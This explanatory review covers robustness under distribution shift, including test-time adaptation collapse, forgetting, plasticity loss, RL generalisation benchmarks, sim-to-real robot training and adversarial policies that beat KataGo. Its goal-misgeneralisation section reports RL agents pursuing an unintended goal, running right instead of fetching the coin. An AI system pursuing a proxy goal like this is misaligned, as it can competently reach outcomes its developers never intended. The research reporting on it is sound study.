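When the teacher is a running average of past students with the usual β of 0.999, its original weights make up less than 1% of it after 5,000 updates. The rest comes from past students, including their mistakes. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Masana and colleagues, 2026) showed that this averaging only delays collapse. Four methods that use it ended up at least 1% less accurate than no adaptation in 21 of 40 long tests. Freezing the teacher at its original weights reduced that number to three.

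A frozen teacher also limits how far the student can adapt. On 20 repetitions of ImageNet-C, freezing the teacher cut CoTTA's accuracy from 52.8% to 35.4%. But the ranking depends on when the test stops. In another CoTTA experiment, a very slowly changing teacher was ahead of the frozen one after 20 repetitions and well behind it after 100. To choose between them, a developer would need to know in advance how long the model will run.

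Published comparisons don't agree well either. On versions of CCC where the unadapted model scores about 17%, PeTTA scored about 36% in the paper that introduced it, 23% in Lim et al. and 13% in Sójka et al. The last result is worse than no adaptation. Differences in setup presumably explain much of the disagreement, but they make it hard to predict how a method will do in a new deployment.

Most of this evidence comes from artificially damaged pictures, and results under natural shifts are mixed. *Evaluating Test-Time Adaptation For Facial Expression Recognition Under Natural Cross-Dataset Distribution Shifts* (Turnbull, Grover and colleagues, 2026) reports gains of up to 11.34% when models moved between collections of faces. *Test-Time Adaptation for EEG Foundation Models* (Lee, Pradeepkumar and Sun, 2026) tested three methods on recordings of brain activity, and they often made performance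 worse. The most reliable, T3A, was the only one with an average gain in all three settings (familiar datasets, unfamiliar datasets, and recordings from sensors in the ear). It leaves the network's weights unchanged and adjusts only the typical features associated with each class.

Adaptation also has to be fast, since a camera or a car can't pause while its model updates. In more than 750 evaluations, *Tempora* (2026) found that how methods ranked without a time limit did not predict how they ranked under time pressure.

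Without labels, developers may also be unable to tell a collapsing model from one whose new patients are mostly healthy. Lim and colleagues found that unnecessary resets did little harm in their tests and could even help, so resetting is a sensible precaution. But developers can't use it to check whether the model's current answers are right.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Continued training can also make a network lose old abilities, even when the new labels are correct. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and it happens because the old and new tasks share weights and training on the new examples doesn't penalise worse performance on the old task.

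Suppose a model outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and both weights are 1. In the old task, the input is (1, 0) and the model correctly outputs 1. In a new task, the input is (1, 1) and the right answer is 3. The model outputs 2, so training raises both weights equally to 1.5. The model now gets the new task right, but it outputs 1.5 on the old one. Weights of 1 and 2 would have solved both tasks.

There are two standard ways to steer training towards such a solution:

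- **Replay** mixes stored examples of the old task into the new training data. In the small case, any error on the input (1, 0) pushes w₁ back towards 1, and w₂ has to supply the rest.
- **Penalties on important weights** need no stored examples. The best-known version is elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017. It adds λ Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)² to the new task's loss, where θᵢ* is a weight's value after the old task and Fᵢ estimates how strongly the old task's predictions depend on it. Here F is large for w₁ and zero for w₂, so training changes only w₂.

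Replay is often impossible after deployment. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) notes that research on test-time adaptation usually assumes that privacy or other constraints make the original data unavailable. Stored examples can also go out of date, and after concept drift their labels may be wrong. Penalties protect old knowledge even when it no longer applies.

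The main risk when a deployed model keeps adapting is that it loses the general ability its developers checked before release. Sójka and colleagues measured this loss as the share of images that the original model got right but the adapted model got wrong. The share rose over time in most experiments with averaged teachers and stayed level with frozen teachers.

Resets also erase what the model has learned about its new surroundings. To limit this, Lim and colleagues added a penalty modelled on elastic weight consolidation, which pulls important weights towards the average values they had before earlier resets. On the twentieth pass through a repeating sequence, the penalty raised accuracy from 41.2% to 43.0% with ROID and from 36.3% to 39.1% with ETA. How much a model forgets also depends on whether it learns from example answers or from rewards, which a later section discusses.

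### Loss of plasticity

Long training can also damage a network's ability to learn anything new. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*, 2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained networks on thousands of tasks in a row, each requiring the network to tell two ImageNet categories apart. Accuracy fell from about 89% on early tasks to about 77% by the 2,000th, roughly the level of a linear model. The networks were tested on each task right after training on it, with correct labels, so forgetting and bad labels cannot explain the fall.

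In a second experiment, a network learned to recognize 100 categories of small pictures, adding five categories at a time and keeping all the earlier pictures in its training data. Its previous learning helped at first, but by the end it was about five percentage points less accurate than a network trained from scratch on the same pictures. Standard reinforcement learning also deteriorated when a simulated four-legged robot had to keep relearning to walk as the floor's friction changed.

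Dohare and colleagues found three signs of the problem inside the networks:

- **Dead units.** A typical unit outputs zero whenever its weighted input is negative. If that happens for every example, the unit contributes nothing and ordinary training cannot revive it, because its gradient is zero too.
- **Large weights.** The average size of the weights keeps growing, which tends to make training slower and less stable.
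- **Less varied features.** Many units come to compute nearly the same thing, so the network has fewer distinct features to build on. (The standard measure is called effective rank.)

Dohare and colleagues' solution, continual backpropagation, adds slow replacement of units to ordinary training. It scores each unit by the typical size of its output multiplied by the size of its outgoing weights. At regular intervals, it gives one of the lowest-scoring units new random incoming weights. It sets the outgoing weights to zero so that the network's answers don't change abruptly, and protects the new unit from replacement for a while. At a rate of one in 10,000 per step, it would replace one unit every 20 steps in a layer of 500. The method maintained the network's ability to learn throughout the experiments. They concluded that lasting learning requires a random component that gradient descent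 lacks.

That conclusion is open to dispute. In *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024), Lyle and colleagues separated several independent causes and found that fixing any one of them was not always enough. But combining two common techniques, normalising each layer's activity and steadily shrinking the weights, worked very well without replacing any units. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) traces the failure to a loss surface that is flat in most directions at the start of a new task, which leaves gradient descent with little to follow. Penalties that keep features varied and weights small preserved plasticity there too.

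*Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025) is closer to Dohare and colleagues' view. It shows mathematically how dead and duplicated units can trap gradient descent, and suggests random disturbances as one way to escape. It also argues that the simple, compact features that help a network generalise under fixed conditions make it harder to retrain later. If so, a model chosen for its performance at launch may be poorly suited to years of updates.

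Test-time collapse has one of the same symptoms. Sójka and colleagues found that features became much less varied as adapting models collapsed. But the cause is different, because those models were learning from their own wrong predictions.

### When the model's decisions change its data

A deployed model can change its own data, as the lender's model did when it led every applicant to wear Oxford shoes. People act on a model's predictions, and their actions alter the records that developers later train on.

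Suppose 40 of every 100 patients with a certain warning sign would deteriorate without treatment. A model flags all 100, the staff treat them, and only 10 deteriorate. A model retrained on these records will estimate the risk for patients with the sign at 10%. If the alarm threshold is 20%, the retrained model will not flag the next 100 patients with the sign, and 40 of them will deteriorate, even though every label in the records was correct. Adding treatment as an input would not solve the problem by itself, because the records contain no untreated patients with the sign.

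When feedback is late, such errors have time to grow. ETA performed best after about 200 updates and then got worse. A model that updates once a minute makes that many in under four hours. If the true outcomes take a month to arrive, it will have made about 43,000 updates before anyone can check the first one.

Predictive policing is a well-documented case, although the evidence comes from a simulation using real records. *To Predict and Serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) applied the published algorithm of PredPol, a company that sold crime forecasts to police departments, to drug offences recorded in Oakland, California. The algorithm repeatedly selected neighbourhoods that already had many recorded offences, even though survey-based estimates suggested drug use was spread much more evenly across the city. Lum and Isaac then assumed that extra patrols would lead police to record 20% more offences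 in the selected areas. When they fed those records back into the algorithm, its forecasts became increasingly concentrated on the same places.

A partial correction is to give each offence less weight the more heavily police patrolled the place where they found it. This requires reliable patrol records, and it can't recover offences in places police didn't patrol.

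## How well do reinforcement-learning policies cope with changed environments?

For a long time, the most common RL benchmarks tested agents in the same environments where they had trained, so a high score could reflect either a general skill or a memorised sequence of moves. Most attempts to tell the two apart use games and simulated robots, with agents that learn one task at a time and don't start from a large pretrained model.

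### How many levels an agent needs

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built a video game called CoinRun for this purpose. The agent starts at the left end of a level, has to get past obstacles and monsters, and earns its only reward by reaching a coin at the right end. A program generates the levels, so researchers can always test an agent on levels it has never played. These are the success rates for the better of two networks after 256 million steps of training:

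| Number of training levels | Success on training levels | Success on new levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 2,000 | 97.8% | 90.9% |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% |

After training on 100 levels, the agent mastered them but failed a third of new levels generated by the same program. With 4,000 training levels, the weaker network still scored 12 points lower on new levels than on those it had trained on. Mazes were harder because the agent saw only its immediate surroundings and had to remember where it had been. With 1,000 training mazes, the gap was 24 points, and closing it completely took more than 64,000.

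Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the test to 16 games, called Procgen. Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance. The researchers also trained agents on levels in a fixed order, roughly as in the older Atari benchmark. These agents got through the first several levels and seemed to be making progress, but randomising the order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the games in general. According to the theory in *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025), generalising from only a few settings is impossible without enough prior knowledge of how they are structured.

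A small gap between scores on familiar and new levels can mean that an agent plays badly on both. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, therefore compared trained agents with random play on eight Procgen games. Training was short (8 million steps, compared with 200 million in the original experiments), so the scores don't show the best that RL can do. In Heist, a maze game, the agents averaged 2.88 on new levels, while random play averaged 3.15. Training for 25 million steps raised the score on familiar levels to 6.94 but didn't improve the score on new ones.

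An agent's test score also depends on how it picks its actions. A policy gives each action a probability, and the tester can either draw actions according to these probabilities or always take the most probable one. In the game Miner, agents that drew their actions scored 5.93 on new levels, about five times the score of random play (1.17). The same agents scored 0.60 when they always took the most probable action. In another game, Fruitbot, always taking the most probable action worked better. Nine of the twelve Procgen codebases that Keshari checked don't explicitly set which method to use when they evaluate agents, so a published gap may partly reflect a choice that nobody made deliberately.

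### Changed colours, cameras and sensors

New Procgen levels differ from old ones in many ways at once. To separate the effects of different changes, Wibowo and colleagues sorted results from two published benchmarks by the five components of an agent's interaction with its environment. One benchmark, RL-ViGen, tests policies that act on camera images. These are success rates for four methods controlling a simulated robot hand, with the easy and hard version of each change:

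| Method | Training conditions | New colours | Moving background or lights | Moved camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VRL3 | 90% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 1.2% | 61% / 22% |
| SGQN | 89% | 62% / 32% | 66% / 32% | 73% / 51% |
| PIE-G | 86% | 65% / 60% | 66% / 56% | 71% / 16% |
| SRM | 67% | 59% / 37% | 50% / 34% | 61% / 13% |

The method that copes best depends on what changes in the environment. VRL3 was the most successful method under training conditions and still succeeded 61% of the time after a small camera move, but it failed completely when the colours changed. PIE-G coped best with hard changes of colour and background, but SGQN did far better than PIE-G when the camera moved a lot.

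Wibowo and colleagues count new colours as a change in the initial state, moving backgrounds as a change in transition dynamics, and a moved camera as a change in observation. This classification is debatable because all three mainly alter the image the policy receives. The table is therefore better evidence about colours and cameras than about whole categories of change.

Performance can also vary a lot within one category of change. In a driving simulator, SRM's return fell from about 92 in training to 90 under mildly changed weather, 45 under severely changed weather and 13 on new road layouts. Wibowo and colleagues classify all three changes as initial-state shifts. DrQ lost the smallest share of its return on the new roads, 58%, but its return fell from only 38 to 16, so relative loss alone can make a mediocre policy look robust.

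The training figures are approximate because Wibowo and colleagues read them off published learning curves with digitising software and averaged the last 10% of training. They don't come from a matched test under unchanged conditions. One method, SVEA, appears to drive better in mildly changed weather (98) than in training (90), which may be an artefact of this procedure. The fall from 90% to 0 is much too large to be explained this way. "Easy" and "hard" also represent different amounts of change in different columns, and the comparison includes no test of statistical significance.

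The other benchmark, Robust-Gymnasium, includes HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. Its policy came from PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard RL method that improves a policy in small steps. The benchmark added random noise either to what the policy observed or to the actions it chose:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Return with noisy observations | Return with noisy actions |
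|---|---|---|
| No noise | 5,751 | 5,751 |
| 0.10 | 901 | 3,790 |
| 0.15 | 616 | 3,072 |

Noise of nominal size 0.10 reduced the policy's return by 84% when added to observations and by 34% when added to actions. This doesn't show that the policy is inherently more sensitive to bad sensors than to bad motors, because observations and actions are different quantities, and 0.10 may be a much larger disturbance to one than to the other. A fair comparison would require realistic noise levels for a particular robot's sensors and motors.

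A third experiment added noise to the reward during training and tested the policies without noise. Their returns were 18% and 10% higher than the baseline's. The experiment compared differently trained policies, so it does not show how an already trained policy responds to a changed reward.

### Agents that keep learning through a change

The policies in these benchmarks were frozen. Wibowo and colleagues also ran an experiment in which agents kept learning while conditions changed. The agents had to reach a target on a 30-by-30 grid with ten obstacles, seeing only the cells around them. The experiment compared three methods. DQN estimates the return from each action and learns from stored experience, while A2C and PPO adjust the policy directly, using recent experience. After 250 of the 400 episodes, one component changed:

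- **Initial state:** the agent started on the right side of the grid instead of at the bottom.
- **Observation:** the agent's view shifted by one cell in both directions.
- **Policy implementation:** the software rounded the network's action scores before choosing an action.
- **Transition dynamics:** the obstacles began to move one cell per step.
- **Reward:** reaching the target earned 1 instead of 10, hitting an obstacle cost 1 instead of 10, and each move cost 0.1 instead of 0.0001.

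To compare the responses, they defined a shift adaptation score between 0 and 1:

score = √(F · E) / (1 + (T/H) · (1 − G) · (1 − E))

E is the success rate at the end of the period after the shift, and G is its rise from the lowest point to the end. H is the length of the period, here 150 episodes. T is the number of episodes after the shift until the success rate recovers to a target of 0.90. It equals H if that never happens and zero if no recovery was needed. F starts from the average success rate after the shift, A, and moves it part of the way towards the average before the shift, B:

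F = A + (B − A) · (1 − A) / (2 − A)

For DQN with the shifted view, the success rate averaged 0.958 before the change and 0.440 after it. It fell as low as 0.168 and ended at 0.612, so G is 0.444. T averaged 127.6 episodes, and F averaged 0.644 over the five runs. (Putting the averages of A and B into the formula gives 0.63 instead, because the formula is not linear.) The numerator is √(0.644 × 0.612) = 0.628, and the denominator is 1 + (127.6/150) × 0.556 × 0.388 = 1.184, so the score is 0.53.

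| What changed | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial state | 0.449 | 0.716 | 0.569 |
| Observation | 0.530 | 0.578 | 0.733 |
| Policy implementation | 0.756 | 0.736 | 0.777 |
| Transition dynamics | 0.837 | 0.446 | 0.386 |
| Reward | 0.657 | 0.605 | 0.544 |

Moving obstacles were the change that DQN handled best and PPO handled worst, but PPO did much better than DQN when the view shifted. Scores varied considerably between the five runs, so several of the smaller differences between methods could be due to chance.

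Oddly, an agent that loses more performance after a shift can get a higher F score. Suppose two agents both average 0.5 after a shift, but one averaged 0.9 before it and the other 0.5. F is 0.63 for the first and 0.5 for the second. The recovery target of 0.90 is also harder for weaker methods to reach. PPO averaged only 0.73 before the shift, so it had to exceed its earlier average to count as recovered. It was probably still improving when conditions changed, so some of its apparent adaptation was probably ordinary learning.

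The success rate in this experiment is a moving average over 50 episodes, so the first episode after a shift can change it by at most 0.02. The published immediate effects, which all lie between −0.020 and 0.004, therefore reveal little about robustness. The experiment is more informative about the following 150 episodes.

### Goal misgeneralisation

When conditions change, a policy can keep its skills but fail because it pursues the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun with the coin in its usual place at the right end of every level, then moved it to random places. The agents still got past the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

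The agent was always rewarded correctly, only for getting the coin. But in training, "go to the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward on every level, so the reward did not distinguish between them. Langosco and colleagues expect an agent in this position to learn whichever goal is easier, and moving right is probably easier than recognising a coin. The same problem arose with the medium-marker patients in the earlier hospital example.

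Success rates can hide this failure because an agent can get the coin without looking for it. In *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, since the coin often lies on the way. Better avoidance of monsters and lava could explain the small difference.

A little of the right kind of variety in training helped a great deal. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of training levels, the agents became much more likely to go for it. If an agent that runs to the right misses 41% of moved coins, as in the 2023 experiment, those levels reduce its training reward by only about 0.8%, yet a difference of roughly this size changed what the agent learned. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could later find them anywhere.

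Other tasks needed more varied training. In a maze where the reward was cheese in the top right corner, agents kept heading for the corner until the cheese had appeared across quite a large region during training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) also found that agents pursued the wrong goal after training across many randomly varied grid worlds.

Color can mislead an agent as well as position. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. In another game, agents earned rewards for opening chests with keys. Keys were scarce in training, and when they became plentiful, the agents routinely collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were worthless.

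Whether these agents really have goals is open to question. Langosco and colleagues' definition requires only that a policy earn little reward and that its behaviour be better explained as pursuing some other reward than as an arbitrary set of responses. More than one explanation can fit the same behaviour. For example, the CoinRun agent might have been heading for the wall behind the coin, though further tests favoured "move right". The practical concern is the same whether or not the agents really have goals, because a competent agent with the wrong aim can reach harmful situations that an incompetent one would never reach.

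### Go programs and unusual opponents

Programs that play the board game Go are a good test of whether great skill is enough for robustness. The rules are fixed, each move offers limited options, and the best programs are far stronger than any human, so they should be very hard to beat if skill is enough. The opponent is part of the program's environment, so a new kind of opponent is a shift in transition dynamics.

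Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent to beat KataGo, a leading program that learned mostly by playing against itself. The opponent practised against a frozen copy of KataGo and won more than 97% of games against it at superhuman settings. It played Go poorly overall, and usually won by letting KataGo form a ring-shaped group of stones, whose danger KataGo did not detect until it was too late. Human experts learned this method and used it to win without a computer's help. The method also worked against other leading programs, including Leela Zero and FineArt, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

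KataGo remains extremely strong against ordinary play. The world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it by two games to one in July 2026 (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*), but the terms heavily favoured him. He had a two-stone head start worth about 17 points, and five hours of thinking time per game plus 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move (羊城晚报, 2026, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*).

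In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three ways to repair the weakness. KataGo's developer had already tried the first, starting a small share of the program's practice games from positions typical of the attack. The retrained program never lost to the original adversary until Tseng and colleagues trained that adversary further, using 8% of the computation that had gone into the defence. The adversary then won 92% of games. Another adversary won 91% of games against a December 2023 version of KataGo with a different trick, which led KataGo to give away two stones needlessly.

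Searching more positions before each move helped KataGo resist attacks, but it remained vulnerable. Search is measured in "visits", roughly the number of positions a program examines before a move, and KataGo is already superhuman with 64. With 65,536 visits, a May 2024 version still lost 56% of its games against a new form of the ring attack.

In the second repair, Tseng and colleagues alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo to beat the latest adversary and training the adversary to beat the new KataGo. With moderate search, the final KataGo beat nearly all the adversaries it had trained against. But a new adversary that it had not trained against won 81% of games at 512 visits, after less than 5% as much training computation as the final KataGo. This adversary also used a ring attack, with differences that a human would find minor. KataGo had learned to handle particular rings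 without learning to defend against ring attacks in general, much as the CoinRun agents learned particular levels.

The third repair replaced the convolutional networks used in KataGo and the other vulnerable programs with a vision transformer. Tseng and colleagues trained a professional-level program this way, but the ring attack beat it too. They now suspect that self-play causes the vulnerability, because a program that only plays against copies of itself may never face an opponent that exploits its weaknesses. They reached this explanation by ruling out the network type and did not test it directly.

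These defeats show how KataGo does against an opponent trained to find its weaknesses, which is a much harder test than an unfamiliar human or a random change. Fraudsters and attackers also look for weaknesses, whereas rain falls regardless of where a driving policy is weak. For systems that face such adversaries, average performance against ordinary opponents is therefore a poor guide. It is unclear how vulnerable the newest Go programs are, because the tests by Tseng and colleagues stop at the May 2024 version and KataGo's training project added a new, very strong large network in April 2026.

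## Can agents be trained in advance for change?

The CoinRun agents from the previous section coped better with new levels when they had trained on more levels. Robot engineers apply the same idea to physical conditions. A real robot can't practise on every kind of ice, and falls can break it, so engineers train policies in simulators and vary the simulation on purpose. They call moving a policy from the simulator to a real robot sim-to-real transfer, and the resulting loss of performance the sim-to-real gap.

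### Three training objectives

Let ξ be one set of conditions, such as a particular friction, payload and motor delay, and let J(π, ξ) be the expected return of policy π under those conditions.

**Domain randomisation** maximises the average return over many simulated conditions:

maximise over π: the average of J(π, ξ), with ξ drawn at random from chosen ranges

1. Engineers decide which properties to vary and how far.
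2. Each training episode starts with a random draw of those properties.
3. The policy acts without being told the draw.
4. Training adjusts the policy to raise its average return over all the draws.

**Robust RL** maximises the worst return over a set U of possible dynamics:

maximise over π: the minimum of J(π, ξ) over all ξ in U

1. Engineers specify the set U.
2. For the current policy, the algorithm searches U for the dynamics that hurt it most.
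3. Training improves the policy under those dynamics, and the search starts again.

According to *ADARL* (2025), this approach goes back to 2005 work by Iyengar and by Nilim and El Ghaoui. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a zero-sum game between the policy and an opponent who picks the dynamics. A common simplifying assumption is that the opponent can choose separately for every state and action. The floor can then be icy under one step and dry under the next, in whatever order is worst for the robot, which can make training more pessimistic than any real floor would justify. Some versions are milder. The survey *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) describes EPOpt, which trains on the worst-scoring part of a collection of simulations, and another method that trains an adversary to push the robot off balance.

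**Meta-RL** trains an agent to infer the current conditions from recent experience and act accordingly. The objective is usually the same average as in domain randomisation, but the policy now has a memory:

maximise over π: the average of J(π, ξ), where π chooses each action using the recent history

1. Each episode starts with a random draw of conditions, as before.
2. The policy's memory records what it did and what happened.
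3. Training rewards the whole episode, so the policy gains by working out the conditions early.
4. After training the weights stay fixed, and only the contents of the memory change.

*Meta-Reinforcement Learning by Tracking Task Non-stationarity* (2021) separates inferring the hidden conditions from choosing actions. One network uses experience to estimate a probability distribution over those conditions, and the policy acts on that distribution and the current state. Such a policy can choose an action partly to learn more about the conditions.

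### The price of robustness

Suppose engineers have to choose between two policies:

| Policy | Return in normal conditions | Return after a shift |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 6 |

Suppose policy A returns 10 without a shift and 0 with one, while policy B returns 7 without it and 6 with it. If the shift has probability q, A averages 10(1 − q) and B averages 7(1 − q) + 6q, or 7 − q. A has the higher average only if q is below one third. Worst-case training selects B whatever the value of q, because B's worst return is 6 and A's is 0.

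B is more robust, but it earns less than A when the shift doesn't come. At q = 5%, A averages 9.5 and B averages 6.95, so B's average return is more than a quarter lower. Whether that is too much to give up depends on what the zero stands for. A is the sensible choice if it stands for a dropped parcel. But if it stands for an injured pedestrian, the designers should probably have scored it far below zero, and the average might then favour B too.

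Worst-case training and domain randomisation can both fail if engineers choose the wrong training conditions. If they leave the shift out of U, the set of conditions used in worst-case training, the method selects A, which earns nothing when the shift occurs. If they add a condition that never occurs, and in which both A and B earn 0, the method selects a third policy that stands still and earns 2 everywhere. Domain randomisation has a similar weakness because engineers choose the probability of each condition. If half of the simulated episodes include the shift, training leads to B even when the real shift is rare.

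An agent that can tell which conditions it is in could do better than both A and B. Suppose it behaves like B for the first tenth of each episode, then switches to A if conditions are normal. It would earn 9.7 in normal conditions and 6 after a shift, which is never worse than B and is better on average than A once q exceeds about 5%. But this assumes that the agent can identify the conditions within a tenth of an episode and survive that long.

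### OpenAI's robot hand

*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) introduced automatic domain randomisation, which sets the range of each simulated property without manual tuning. Training starts in one simulated environment based on measurements of the real robot. The program repeatedly picks a property, such as friction, and tests the policy with that property at one end of its current range. The range widens at that end if the policy does well and narrows if it does badly.

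The researchers first tested the method on turning a block to requested orientations, up to 50 in a row. They ran ten trials of each policy on the real hand:

| Training | Average successes in simulation | Average successes on the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges set by hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic ranges, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic ranges, longer and larger run | 46.7 | 32.0 |

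The first two policies did about equally well in simulation, but the second did five times as well on the real hand. Manual ranges had worked better in an earlier project, whose policy averaged 18.8 successes. When the researchers reran that policy after changes to the robot's set-up, it averaged 4.0.

Randomising the images mattered even more for the vision system. Without it, the network's average error in judging the cube's orientation was 4° in simulation and 129° on real images. With it, the average error was 7° in simulation and 8° on real images.

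In two of ten trials, the best policy completed a sequence as hard as solving a thoroughly scrambled Rubik's cube, and in six it got at least halfway. In those trials, sensors inside the cube reported the angles of its faces. When the policy used cameras alone, it got halfway twice and never finished. Training used about 13,000 years of simulated experience.

All of these policies had memory, so the real trials don't separate the effect of randomisation from that of adaptation. Simulated tests give some idea of the effect of adaptation. The policy took about 5.6 seconds for its first flip of the cube and about 4 seconds for later ones, and erasing its memory partway through slowed it down again. This slowdown was smaller than the initial delay because the cube also starts each trial in a random position. Only part of the improvement therefore came from learning about the conditions. After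 the researchers disabled a random joint, the policy failed more often at first, then gradually but never completely recovered.

### Rapid motor adaptation

Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, designed a method for four-legged robots that makes adaptation a separate component, which makes it easier to measure. It has two training phases, both in simulation:

1. A base policy learns to walk with help that a real robot wouldn't have. An encoder compresses 17 facts about the conditions, including friction, payload and the strength of each motor, into eight numbers z, and the policy uses z to choose its actions.
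2. An adaptation module learns to estimate z from the last half second of the robot's states and actions. Training minimises the squared difference between the estimate and the true z.

On the real robot, the module supplies a new estimate ten times a second, and the base policy acts on the latest one. Carrying a load or standing on something slippery makes a joint move differently from how the policy commanded, and the module is meant to infer the conditions from that difference.

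In simulation, under conditions slightly beyond the training ranges, a policy trained with domain randomisation alone succeeded 62.4% of the time. Adding the adaptation module raised this to 73.5%, and a policy given the true value of z, which represents the conditions, reached 76.2%. The module therefore achieved about 80% of the gain possible from knowing the conditions perfectly.

Kumar, Fu and colleagues also ran the real robot with and without the module, usually five times per task. With the module, the 12 kg robot could carry up to 12 kg, twice the largest payload in training, while without it the robot rarely fell but stopped moving forward at payloads above 8 kg. However, this comparison exaggerates the benefit of adaptation, because the base policy had learned to depend on z. In simulation, it did worse without the module (52.1%) than a policy trained by ordinary randomisation.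 The full system also crossed an oily patch in 90% of runs and walked down a hiking trail's stairs in 70%, although its training had included no stairs.

### Drones

Racing drones show the price of robustness clearly, since every bit of caution costs speed. Ferede, Blaha and colleagues (2025), in *One Net to Rule Them All*, trained policies for a small drone with different amounts of randomisation around its measured properties. They also trained one general policy, with ranges wide enough to cover both this drone and a larger one. None of the policies had memory. These are the numbers of gates the small drone passed in 12 seconds:

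| Randomisation | Simulated flights | Three real flights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 5 to 7 |
| 10% | 46 | 38 or 39 |
| 20% | 43 | 35 or 36 |
| 30% | 41 | 37 |
| General policy for both drones | 42 | 31 |

The drone failed to race without randomisation in training, but a small amount was enough for it to succeed. More randomisation gave no further benefit in these flights, and policies trained to cover a second drone passed about a fifth fewer gates. The wider ranges were still useful, because in simulation the specialised policies crashed almost every time on the drone they hadn't trained for.

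Ferede and colleagues also tried giving the network its recent history and the true properties of the drone. Neither clearly improved its return in simulation. This is surprising if adaptation is as useful as the results with legged robots suggest. The researchers thought longer training or different settings might change the result.

Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025), in *RAPTOR*, had more success with memory. They trained 1,000 separate policies, each for a different simulated drone, and then trained one small network with memory to imitate all of them. It flew ten real drones weighing between 32 g and 2.4 kg without further training. On one of these, its average error in following a figure-eight path was 0.19 m, compared with 0.17 m for a policy trained for that drone. A linear formula could estimate the drone's thrust-to-weight ratio quite accurately from the network's memory, which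 is good evidence that the network was inferring the drone's physical properties.

The network was trained on drones with thrust-to-weight ratios of up to 5. On a simulated drone with a ratio of about 12, it stayed in control but made large errors in height, which disappeared when the researchers capped the ratio at 5. On some real drones it also bobbed up and down. The researchers reproduced this in simulation by delaying the velocity readings by 10 to 30 milliseconds, and concluded that such delays mattered more than errors in the simulated physics. Randomising mass and thrust during training doesn't prepare a network for late sensor readings. Such delays may be easy to overlook, since none of the RL studies that Wibowo and colleagues selected for their review tested a change in the observation mechanism.

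In April 2025, Delft University of Technology's drone, trained with randomisation, beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi using only an onboard camera and motion sensors. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) reports that the drone's fastest policy finished the course in under 17 seconds, while its most reliable policy took about 23 seconds and completed 88.4% of 43 flights. The reliable policy was trained with wider randomisation but also with different rewards, so randomisation accounts for only part of the difference in speed.

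The simulator predicted the drone's completion times well but its crashes poorly, because it did not accurately model errors in estimating position from the camera. Real data helped with this. Crashes and repairs tended to shift the camera, so the team would fly the course with a cautious policy and then use the images to work out the camera's new angle.

### Walking robots

In *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (Naik, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a four-legged robot learned to walk in under 20 minutes of training on a single consumer graphics card. On wet vinyl, a policy trained with varied friction never fell forward in ten trials, while one trained with fixed friction fell three times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The results were clearer in a harder test, walking across the side of a slope. A policy trained with no randomisation fell in nine of ten trials,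 and one trained with varied friction but only on flat ground fell in some. A policy trained on slopes, the third policy in the example above, either got across or stopped partway and stood still. Naik and colleagues suggest that it learned to stop because it was penalised for falling.

On flat ground, the policy without randomisation did about as well as the others, so a test under easy conditions would not have shown that it was fragile.

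A more direct comparison of the methods comes from Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Domain Randomization*. They gave a 19 kg two-legged robot a 15 kg payload, or put it on a slippery floor. Narrow randomisation covered neither condition, and wide randomisation covered both. They also tested rapid motor adaptation with the wide ranges, and two methods that used about 30 minutes of data from the new conditions. The first, system identification, estimates the payload and friction from the data and retrains the policy in a simulator with those values. The second is their own method:

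1. During ordinary training, a neural network learns to predict the robot's next state from its recent states and actions.
2. Twenty versions of the policy, including earlier and less polished ones, control the robot under the new conditions.
3. The network trains further on the resulting data, so that its predictions match the new conditions.
4. The policy practises inside the network's predictions, with a penalty for situations in which the network is uncertain.

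The success rates come from a simulator that the policies hadn't trained in:

| Method | Heavy payload | Slippery floor |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow randomisation | 3% | 54% |
| Wide randomisation | 0% | 0% |
| Wide randomisation with rapid motor adaptation | 70% | 95% |
| System identification | 96% | 0% |
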